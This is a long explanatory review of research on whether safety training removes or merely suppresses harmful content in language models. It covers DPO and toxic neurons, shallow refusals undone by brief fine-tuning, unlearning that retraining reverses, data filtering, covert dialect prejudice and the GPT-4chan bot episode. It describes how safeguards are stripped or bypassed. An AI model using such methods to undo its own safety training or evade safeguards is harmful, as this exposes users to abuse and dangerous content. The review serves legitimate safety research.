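The experiments with novels, including Liu and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, showed that some memorized text remains in a model's weights after safety training. But developers use safety training mainly against abuse, prejudice and dangerous instructions, and it might affect that content more than it affects novels. People who argue about whether it removes such content or only hides it often mean different things by "removal".

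### Three things removal can mean

Suppose a model learned the meaning of the coded insult from the hypothetical forum thread, then went through safety training. In the weakest sense, the training removed the insult if the model no longer uses or explains it. Anyone with access to the chatbot can test this by asking about the insult in many ways. Safety benchmarks apply the same kind of test on a larger scale. Testers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it fulfills, so the result covers only those requests.

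In a stronger sense, the insult is gone only if nothing in the model's internal activity reflects its meaning. Testing this requires access to the weights. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from the internal activity whether a text is, for example, abusive.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Maruyama and Pace trained probes on the internal activity of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model at 39 points in its training. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly near the very start, when the model had learned almost nothing, apparently because certain words marked the harmful requests. When the researchers reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their write-up is exploratory, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing,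 so it deserves little weight by itself, but the warning about probes is still sensible.

Removal in the strongest sense means that nobody can recover the insult's meaning from the model without teaching the model that meaning again. To test this, researchers alter or retrain the finished model and see whether the content returns. If the new training data explains the insult, the model may have relearned it from that data, so a fair test needs either a comparison model that never learned the insult or an alteration that adds no new text. Unlearning methods are designed to achieve this kind of removal, whereas ordinary safety training is mostly meant to change what a model says.

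### How preference training lowers toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what one kind of safety training did inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations for the same prompt. In this case one continuation was clean and the other toxic. For each pair, the training procedure tries to reduce this penalty:

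−log σ( β log [*p*(clean) / *p*₀(clean)] − β log [*p*(toxic) / *p*₀(toxic)] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and *p*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can drift from the original. The penalty shrinks when the model makes the clean continuation more likely than the original did, or the toxic one less likely. It depends only on output probabilities, so a model can reduce it without losing anything it learned about insults.

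Before this training, Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity inside the original model. They trained a probe on about 560,000 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it correctly classified 94% of a held-out set. The probe also gave them a direction in the model's internal space, and the further the model's state lies in that direction, the more toxic the text tends to be.

They then searched for the parts of the model that push its state that way. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and together they add this to the internal state:

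*m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + *m*₃**v**₃ + …

Each **v** is a neuron's output, which the weights fix in advance, and each *m* is how strongly the current text activates that neuron. GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 of these neurons. The researchers selected the 128 whose outputs were closest to the toxic direction. One of them made words such as "idiots," "stupid" and "smug" more likely. To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers subtracted one neuron's output from the model's final internal state. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

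DPO lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, yet it hardly changed the model's weights, including those that determine what the toxic neurons output. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the model's internal state, so the text activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that the capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed."

A small edit to the trained model, which involved no new text, raised the score to 0.458, about where it had started. The model could not have relearned its insults from the edit, so it must have kept them. This makes the result unusually clear evidence that the edit recovered content the model already had.

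The near-identical weights are weaker evidence than they may seem. Tiny changes were enough to halve the toxicity, so they might also erase a faint trace, such as what a model kept from one forum thread. Lee and colleagues showed that a general ability to produce abuse survived in one small model, but they did not trace any particular document.

### The same question in newer models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, re-examined this account by testing how much of the improvement came from quieting the toxic neurons. In each of four original models, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after DPO, changed nothing else, and measured toxicity again.

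| Model | Original toxicity | With only the toxic neurons adjusted | After DPO | Share of the drop explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

(The scores for GPT-2 medium differ from Lee and colleagues' partly because the two teams used different programs to rate toxicity.)

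Quieting the most toxic neurons explains little of how DPO reduces toxicity, especially in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small changes in activity throughout each model. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted away from the toxic direction and the others shifted toward it, for a net decrease in toxicity. Part of the decrease came from neurons that push against toxicity, which DPO made more active.

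This corrects the earlier explanation of how DPO works but leaves its main finding in place. Training barely changed the neurons' outputs in any of the four models. Yang, Sondej and colleagues suggest that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disruption almost anywhere could bring them back. That goes beyond their experiments, which measured where the reduction in toxicity came from, not how easily someone could reverse it. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could be fragile, but it could also be harder to undo than a change to a few.

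### The opening words of an answer

Research on refusals suggests that harmful content persists after safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The share of harmful answers was 68.6% for the base Llama model and 0% for the trained one, and 85.4% for the base Gemma model and 2.1% for the trained one. The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

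The researchers then had the base models continue an answer that began "I apologize, but I cannot." Harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. Neither base model had gone through safety training, but both had learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues. A developer could therefore make a model look almost completely safe just by making the first few words of a refusal more likely.

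To see whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same instructions and went through them token by token. At each position they measured how far the trained model's predictions differed from the base model's:

D = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

The sum runs over every possible next token, *p* is the safety-trained model's probability for that token, and *q* is the probability from the base model, which has had no safety training. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. D was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterward, so once the answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted much the same text as the base model.

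The usual safety training methods are likely to change mainly how a model begins its answer to a harmful request. People who write example answers for training hardly ever start one harmfully and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it almost never writes the later parts of harmful ones once it reliably opens with a refusal, so the training has little chance to penalize them.

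A very short round of further training undid the Llama model's refusals, raising the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. This is a less clean test of recovery than Lee and colleagues' edit, because the extra training data itself contained harmful answers. But there was so little of this data that most of what the model wrote afterward presumably came from pretraining.

These results describe two models from 2023 and early 2024, and later work suggests that developers can do better. Qi and colleagues extended the effect deeper into the answer by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that trains in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with the staged method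 and 3.3 with standard DPO. A model trained this way would resist a harmful answer well past its opening words.

Deeper suppression protects users better, but it is still a change in what the model is likely to write. Measuring that change doesn't show whether the model still represents the harmful content, or how much work it would take to make the model produce it again.

### Two models that refuse equally well

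Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, asked whether models with the same refusal behavior can differ internally. They used three models from the 2024 Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They trained another copy to give harmful answers to the same requests, then gave it the same safety training.

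On HarmBench, a standard test, both copies then gave harmful answers to fewer than one in 200 requests on average. A tester who saw only their output could not have told which copy had the harmful history.

The team examined the model's internal state using a tool called a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how the state partway through the model's layers would normally carry forward to the final layer, then converts the result into a ranked list of words. The team kept the top 20 words at four points in each answer to 800 harmful requests, and averaged over layers from just before the middle of the model to near its end.

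Another language model then classified the words without being told which copy they came from. It first checked whether each word was a concrete concept relevant to the request, then assigned it a role, such as a harmful goal, a means of causing harm, recognition of a danger, or a safety measure. The main score counts only harmful goals and means of causing harm.

In the 4-billion-weight model, the copy with the harmful history averaged 0.106 more of these words per list of 20. That is about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The gaps at the other sizes were smaller:

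| Model size | Average gap | Range across eight kinds of harm | Gap with a simpler lens (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 4 billion | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.15 | 0.04 |

In the largest model, the gap was negative for cyberattacks and for hate and harassment, meaning that the copy without the harmful history had more such words. The size of the gap also depends on the tool. The simpler lens, which skips the estimate of how the state carries forward, showed no clear gap in the smallest model. Another version, which used the same estimate for both copies, showed a gap of 0.30 in the 4-billion-weight model. The direction of the overall result is therefore more reliable than its size.

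The language model used as a judge may also mistake recognizing a harm for pursuing it. In one published example, a user asks how to lie on a job application, and the model refuses. The lens picks up the word "misleading," which the judge counted as a harmful goal, but a model could just as easily need that word to recognize why it should refuse. Human reviewers agreed with the judge about the relevance of 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms, but only the judge decided whether a word reflected recognizing a harm or pursuing it.

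The team also tested how easily harmful behavior returned by giving both copies the same additional harmful training. After a small amount, the 4-billion-weight copy with the harmful history gave harmful answers to 44.8% of requests, compared with 32.9% for the other copy. The difference disappeared with more training. In the largest model, the early gap was only four percentage points, smaller than the seven or eight points by which results varied between runs. The 4-billion-weight result is good evidence that the earlier harmful training had a lasting effect. But the second copy also began giving harmful answers quickly, even though its only earlier exposure to harmful content would have been in pretraining.

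*DANGERLENS* therefore shows that models can refuse equally often and still differ internally. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models, because the models tested were small and two years old, and the team did only three training runs at each size. Safety training was a single pass through 1,000 examples, far fewer than Olmo 3's developers used.

More importantly, the exposure to harmful content came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. A thousand examples of harmful answers teach a model both facts about harm and a habit of complying with harmful requests. Hateful or dangerous pages scattered through trillions of tokens could have a weaker effect, or one that is harder to remove. The main comparison is also between two finished models, so it can't be used to measure how much of the original effect the safety training erased.

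### A prejudice that safety training missed

Toth-Rohonyi complained that ChatGPT's guardrails hide bias without fixing it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for something like this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested models for prejudice against speakers of African American English without mentioning race.

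Hofmann and colleagues took their method from sociolinguistics, where researchers play people recordings in different dialects and ask what they think of the speakers. They gave the models pairs of tweets with the same meaning. One might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," and its partner "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream." They compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer. They also used unpaired tweets, which are closer to real use because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

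Across 12 versions of five models, the words the models associated with African American English were strongly negative. They most closely matched stereotypes about African Americans that a study recorded among Americans in 1933. Text in other dialects or with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard English can't explain it.

The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

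To find out what safety training does to this prejudice, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback. They scored the five adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt score comes from prompts that mention African Americans, and the covert score comes from prompts that contain only the dialect.

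| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 | Significant improvement |
| Covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 | No significant difference |

GPT-3.5 would therefore have given a user who asked about African Americans a much more positive picture than GPT-3 would, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Their direct comparison doesn't support that, because the difference in strength could easily be due to chance. The two models may also differ in ways other than feedback training.

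One proposed explanation is that training addressed only the racism its designers had in mind. Data filters and feedback target explicitly racist statements, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. On this view, the covert prejudice was already hard to see before safety training, and the training neither removed nor hid it.

This is a poor argument for releasing an unfiltered model. The researchers found the prejudice in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, safety training included, because they used a test designed to detect it. Reading more output from an unfiltered version might not have helped. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) report covert bias in housing decisions against African American and Nigerian varieties of English, and warn that audits of generated text alone tend to miss it.

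### Tests on later models

The prejudice persisted in the next generation of models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and a small OpenAI model, all with safety training. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They gave African American English worse ratings overall, and the gap grew when they rated both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants.

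Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that overt bias had decreased, but the two studies measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of individual tweets. Safety training might teach a model to speak well of a group without changing how it rates someone's writing.

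The team then fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model scored the tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it scored them side by side. Training can evidently reduce covert prejudice, which persisted partly because few developers had tried to train it away.

Its origin is harder to determine. Hofmann and colleagues attribute it to the web, where people mock the dialect with exaggerated imitations, but they didn't test this by removing such pages and retraining a model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to other possible causes in its review of earlier research. Data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, as the word list used on C4 did, and the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets. Reward models, which score answers during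 later training, also tend to give text in the dialect lower scores.

If developers remove most ordinary writing in a dialect from the corpus, mocking imitations may make up more of what a model learns about it. The model's prejudice against the dialect would then reflect what developers removed as well as what they left in, and later training could have added to it. Someone who assumed that the prejudice simply exposed harmful training data would overlook the possible effects of the removal and the later training.

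### What refusing requires

A model that had lost all trace of harmful content would have trouble avoiding it. A model has to distinguish a request for ways to hurt someone from a question about first aid in order to decline the first. It has to have learned what a coded insult means to avoid using it or to help a moderator catch it. Some of the knowledge of harmful content that researchers find inside a safety-trained model may therefore help keep the model safe.

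*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signs inside a model that its answer is harmful become clearer the further it gets into that answer, at least when researchers read them at a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A developer could therefore use these signs to stop the answer partway.

Maruyama and Pace extracted internal directions for harmfulness from Olmo at different stages of training. Those extracted after assistant training steered the finished model's behavior much better than those from pretraining. Assistant training may have sharpened the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A simpler explanation is that directions taken from nearly the same model fit it better. Either way, a finished model's representation of harm doesn't necessarily come from harmful web pages in its pretraining data.

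Knowledge of something harmful is also different from approval of it. A historian can explain a racist slogan without believing it, and a model can associate the slogan with the people who used it without becoming more likely to use it. The toxic neurons in GPT-2, however, did make abuse more likely, and the hidden dialect prejudice affected the models' decisions about people. The extra words in *DANGERLENS* are harder to interpret, because the copy that produced more of them refused just as reliably until someone retrained it.

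Safety training is useful even if it changes only a model's behavior. Someone using a chatbot on a company's website can't alter its weights, so getting fewer harmful answers is most of what matters to them. The change in behavior is less reassuring when anyone can download the weights, because others can retrain the model to undo it.

### Is "conceals" the right word?

People who say that safety training conceals harmful content are right that the training does not simply delete such content. In the models researchers have examined most closely, the ability to produce toxic text survived and returned after small changes. "Conceals" also fits GPT-3.5 in one respect, because an auditor who checked only what the model said about African Americans would have judged it too favorably.

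The word "conceals" suggests that the content was in plain view before training, but covert dialect prejudice was just as hard to see in GPT-3, which had no feedback training. The word can also suggest an intention to deceive the public, which none of these experiments tested. DPO trains a model to favor clean text over toxic text, and a developer would use it the same way whether the aim was to deceive the public or only to protect users from abuse.

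Describing safety training as hiding harmful content is misleading mainly because it suggests that people could read the training data if the developer removed the safety training. Lee and colleagues recovered GPT-2's tendency to write insults, but not a record of the pages that had taught the model to do so. "Suppresses" is more accurate because it means that a model is less likely to produce something, without implying that the original source is still there to be seen.

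## Can harmful content be taken out of a model?

Safety training mostly suppresses harmful content, so removing it requires another method. Developers can delete or rewrite harmful documents before pretraining so that the model never learns from the originals. They can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to delete specific knowledge from a finished model. Deleting documents before pretraining has worked much better than unlearning for technical knowledge, but its results are mixed for abuse and compliance with harmful requests.

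### Models that never studied dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

To decide which documents to remove, the team started with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge that is harmless in itself. WMDP comes with 24,453 documents on the biology it covers. A language model listed key terms from these documents, and a program searched the whole training corpus for them. The strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

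A word list like this also catches harmless pages, such as advice on hospital hygiene. The team therefore built a weaker filter that used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep those it classified as safe. This filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, where guessing would get a quarter. The filtered models did no better than chance when the questions came without answer options. They did somewhat better with the options, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The team found no overall decline on tests of other subjects.

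O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had missed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

A second test gives better evidence of whether the knowledge was still in the weights. The team took copies of the unfiltered model and protected them with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. They then trained the protected copies and the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology in question. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the protected copies answered the biology questions again. The filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the protected copies dangerous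 biology, so they must have kept that knowledge all along.

The resistance has limits. As the team points out, anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run many more, and 300 million tokens is not many. Good training material may be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models lacked this knowledge but answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defenses worked when the team both trained a model further and gave it the abstract.

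These models were fairly small and had no training as assistants, and the questions covered only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Within those limits, filtering comes close to complete removal, because the models produced the knowledge only when it was taught to them again or included in the prompt.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's experiment is often summarized as a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared models trained with and without it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the team counted only the part of each score above that:

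(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

Filtering reduced the model's above-chance score by 33%, but the raw drop was only 2.9 percentage points, partly because the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance. Other abilities did not decline significantly. The study left for future work how much of the lost ability further training could restore.

In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, the most accurate classifier was a large Claude model working from written instructions. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A developer whose filter scores well in testing can therefore still be wrong about what the model learned.

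OpenAI has published less. According to its *gpt-oss* documentation, the company reused filters built for GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, for its downloadable gpt-oss models. OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous through further training. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, the model still did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Filtering may have helped, but OpenAI describes no unfiltered version of the model that would show how much.

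Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, complained about this secrecy in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). She said the large companies could filter their data this way, "and who knows if they do it."

### Rewriting harmful pages

Deleting a page also deletes whatever was useful in it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the useful part. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately unsafe ones with explanations and context. One page, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was.

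The team rewrote the worst pages as dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, then turned the dialogues into short moral lessons as well. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text so the model would learn to associate the tag with harm. A program can then steer the model's answers away from wording that makes the tag likely.

The models had 1.7 billion weights. After pretraining, all of them went through ordinary safety training, and the team then trained them on harmless math problems to see whether the safety would last. This table shows the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled at the end:

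| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added too | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added too | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added too | about 8% |

Before the math training, every model had refused nearly all harmful requests, so a test at that point would have missed these differences.

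Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only after pretraining, and that model fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests. They conclude that later training does not erase what a model learns in pretraining ("alignment is *not* unlearning"). The comparison between 8% and 30% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the timing of the tags can't explain the whole gap. The 8% model apparently also learned from the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, whereas the 30% model had ordinary pretraining.

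Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained some models on the rewritten and tagged data from the start. Others began with safe pages only and switched to that data after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never switched. With ordinary text generation, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. When the program used the tags to steer the output, using the rewritten and tagged data from the start worked best. Models that switched later also saw less of that data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity, though more of the data didn't always make models safer.

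Both studies found that training only on safe pages gave poor protection. In Sam and colleagues' tests, it produced the least safe base models under ordinary generation. Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering works better on knowledge than on behavior. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts come from a small number of documents. It needs very little knowledge to be rude or go along with a bad request, and it may need some exposure to harm to recognize what it should refuse. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by filtering out both kinds of content in the same set of models.

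Rewriting the data also complicates the idea of an unfiltered model, because rewritten pages, like the instruction data in Olmo 3 Base, can teach a base model to decline requests before any safety training. In Maini and colleagues' tests, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while the one trained on treated data completed 11%. Developers can also change the data mix without removing anything. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the existing data improved a model's later behavior with little loss of general ability.

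### Unlearning a finished model

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so many researchers have looked for a way to remove content afterward. In a typical unlearning method, the developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Further training then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(keep) − L(forget)

L is the model's average penalty for predicting the text badly. Training keeps this penalty low on the "keep" examples to preserve the model's abilities, and raises it on the "forget" examples to make the unwanted text improbable. The penalty on the "forget" examples has no upper limit, so training for too long can damage the whole model.

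This quantity, like the penalty in preference training, depends only on the model's output, so it can fall without the model losing the knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, describes other methods that intervene while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged, so they are even less likely to delete anything.

As early as 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts* reported that extra training on selected text made a model less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but that certain prompts could still bring it out. The paper raises the question of whether a language model can ever fully forget toxic text it learned in pretraining.

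Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a good test of this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others. They chose facts so that nobody could guess the others from the ones used in retraining. If the model still answered correctly, it must have kept those facts through the unlearning, because it couldn't have learned them from the retraining.

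The retrained models regained 88% of their original accuracy. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly before unlearning would answer about 53 correctly after unlearning and retraining. The unlearning methods of the time had therefore mostly made the facts harder to retrieve.

Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that many published tests are too easy. Researchers often teach a model new facts in a short extra round of training and then try to remove them. One reason, according to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), is that the original corpus is often unavailable, so researchers can't be sure what else the model has seen. But facts taught this way may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, which is where most of the harmful content in dispute comes from.

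Newer studies describe more ways to recover the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which rewording or translating a question was enough to get a supposedly forgotten answer. A likely explanation, given in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), is that training a model to forget a fact may change how the model retrieves it without removing it.

A model can also work out a missing fact from others, which *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tries to prevent. If a model has really forgotten the address of the woman in the forum thread but still knows that she lives above a certain bakery and where the bakery is, it can reconstruct the address. The paper's method maps such chains of related facts and removes the smallest set of facts needed to break them all. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than with methods that remove one fact at a time.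 But someone has to find the chains first, and a fact with many connections may have a lot of them.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice practicality, completeness or robustness. For now, a developer's claim to have "unlearned" harmful content deserves about as much trust as a claim that safety training has removed it, because someone who altered the model might well recover the content.

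### What filters throw away

The word list used on C4 removed far more African American English than White-aligned English, and newer filters have similar problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the data.

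In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested individual sentences from Common Crawl with four pretraining filters and three programs of the kind developers use as output filters. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%.

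These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show what share of all mentions a developer would lose. A high rate for one filter could partly mean that the other filters rarely flagged the same sentences. The earlier comparison of dialects in C4 is better evidence of how much text filtering removes.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This isn't a general error rate, because the researchers had picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed. One filter flagged medical advice about how to examine a wart. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that one of the output filters classed as toxic or demeaning, and none of the four was designed to find private data.

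Filters also remove useful knowledge. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on safe pages answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while the model trained on the treated data throughout answered 12.7%. Part of that gap may come from the extra synthetic text. More precise filters could help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces unwanted abilities just as much and harms useful ones less. But Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

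Even filters meant only to improve a language model can make it worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters for quality rather than safety, argues that a model can perform best when its training data isn't filtered.

### Can toxic data make a model easier to correct?

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from training data made models less likely to write such text but also less able to identify it.

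Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this further by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion weights on C4 and mixed in posts from 4chan, a message board known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%. The amount of C4 stayed the same. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The best results came from the model with 10% 4chan posts. This table compares its toxicity with that of the C4 model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

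| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO (preference training) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means pushing a model's internal state away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues think this works better after exposure to 4chan because the model represents toxicity more distinctly. They measure how far a concept overlaps with others as

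E = max |**v** · **w**|

where **v** is the direction for the concept, **w** runs over the directions for all other concepts, and each direction has length 1. If E is high, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs something unrelated. In a tiny artificial model, E fell for a rare pattern as the researchers added more examples of it.

Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it reduced the C4 model's, while weak steering had little effect on that ability in either model. The models were also small, and C4 contains some abuse, so the experiment compares training on some toxic text with training on much more of it. The results give developers of large models a reason to keep some toxic text in their training data, but don't show that they should add 4chan posts. A developer who kept such text could end up with a better-behaved chatbot trained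 on a more toxic corpus.

The first row of the table is some of the best evidence that a base model's output can reflect its corpus. Models with more 4chan posts in their data, up to a share of 20%, wrote more toxic text when nobody corrected them. But Li and colleagues could see this only because they built several nearly identical models and gave them the same prompts. The public would have only one model and nothing to compare it with. After preference training, the model with more toxic data wrote less toxic text.

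### What the public would see

If a company filtered its training data and then released the model without safety training or an output filter, the public would see only the effects of the data that remained. Before training the strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*, its developers deleted documents about dangerous biology from the web data they had collected, along with many harmless ones. Someone who questioned that model about dangerous biology would get poor answers and might wrongly conclude that the original web data contained little on the subject. No change to the finished model could reveal which documents had been deleted.

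A good answer would be ambiguous too. The filter could have missed a document, or the model could have learned the answer from later training or pieced it together from harmless sources. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalog and a logistics tutorial that could each pass a filter.

Young's paper, a proposal without experiments, points out that people can read the documents a filter rejects. Those documents would show what a developer had collected and chosen to remove, which the model cannot show, with or without its safeguards.

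## What harm could releasing an unfiltered model do?

People who want to release an unfiltered model to expose the harmful content in its training data have to weigh what it would reveal against the harm it could do. That harm depends on what the model can produce and whether people could already get it elsewhere. The best-documented case is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and machine learning researcher, released in June 2022.

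### GPT-4chan

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download, on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts came from a public archive that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues had released with their paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). The archive holds 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019.

He then used the model to run bots on /pol/ without telling anyone there. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) reports that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about 10% of all posts on the board. That share is plausible, because the board averaged about 112,000 posts a day in the years the archive covers. Users noticed the flood of posts, and some blamed a government agent or a team of people. Blank posts eventually revealed the bots, because the model had learned to imitate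 people who post a picture with no text, but the bots couldn't post pictures. After Kilcher removed them, users went on accusing one another of being bots.

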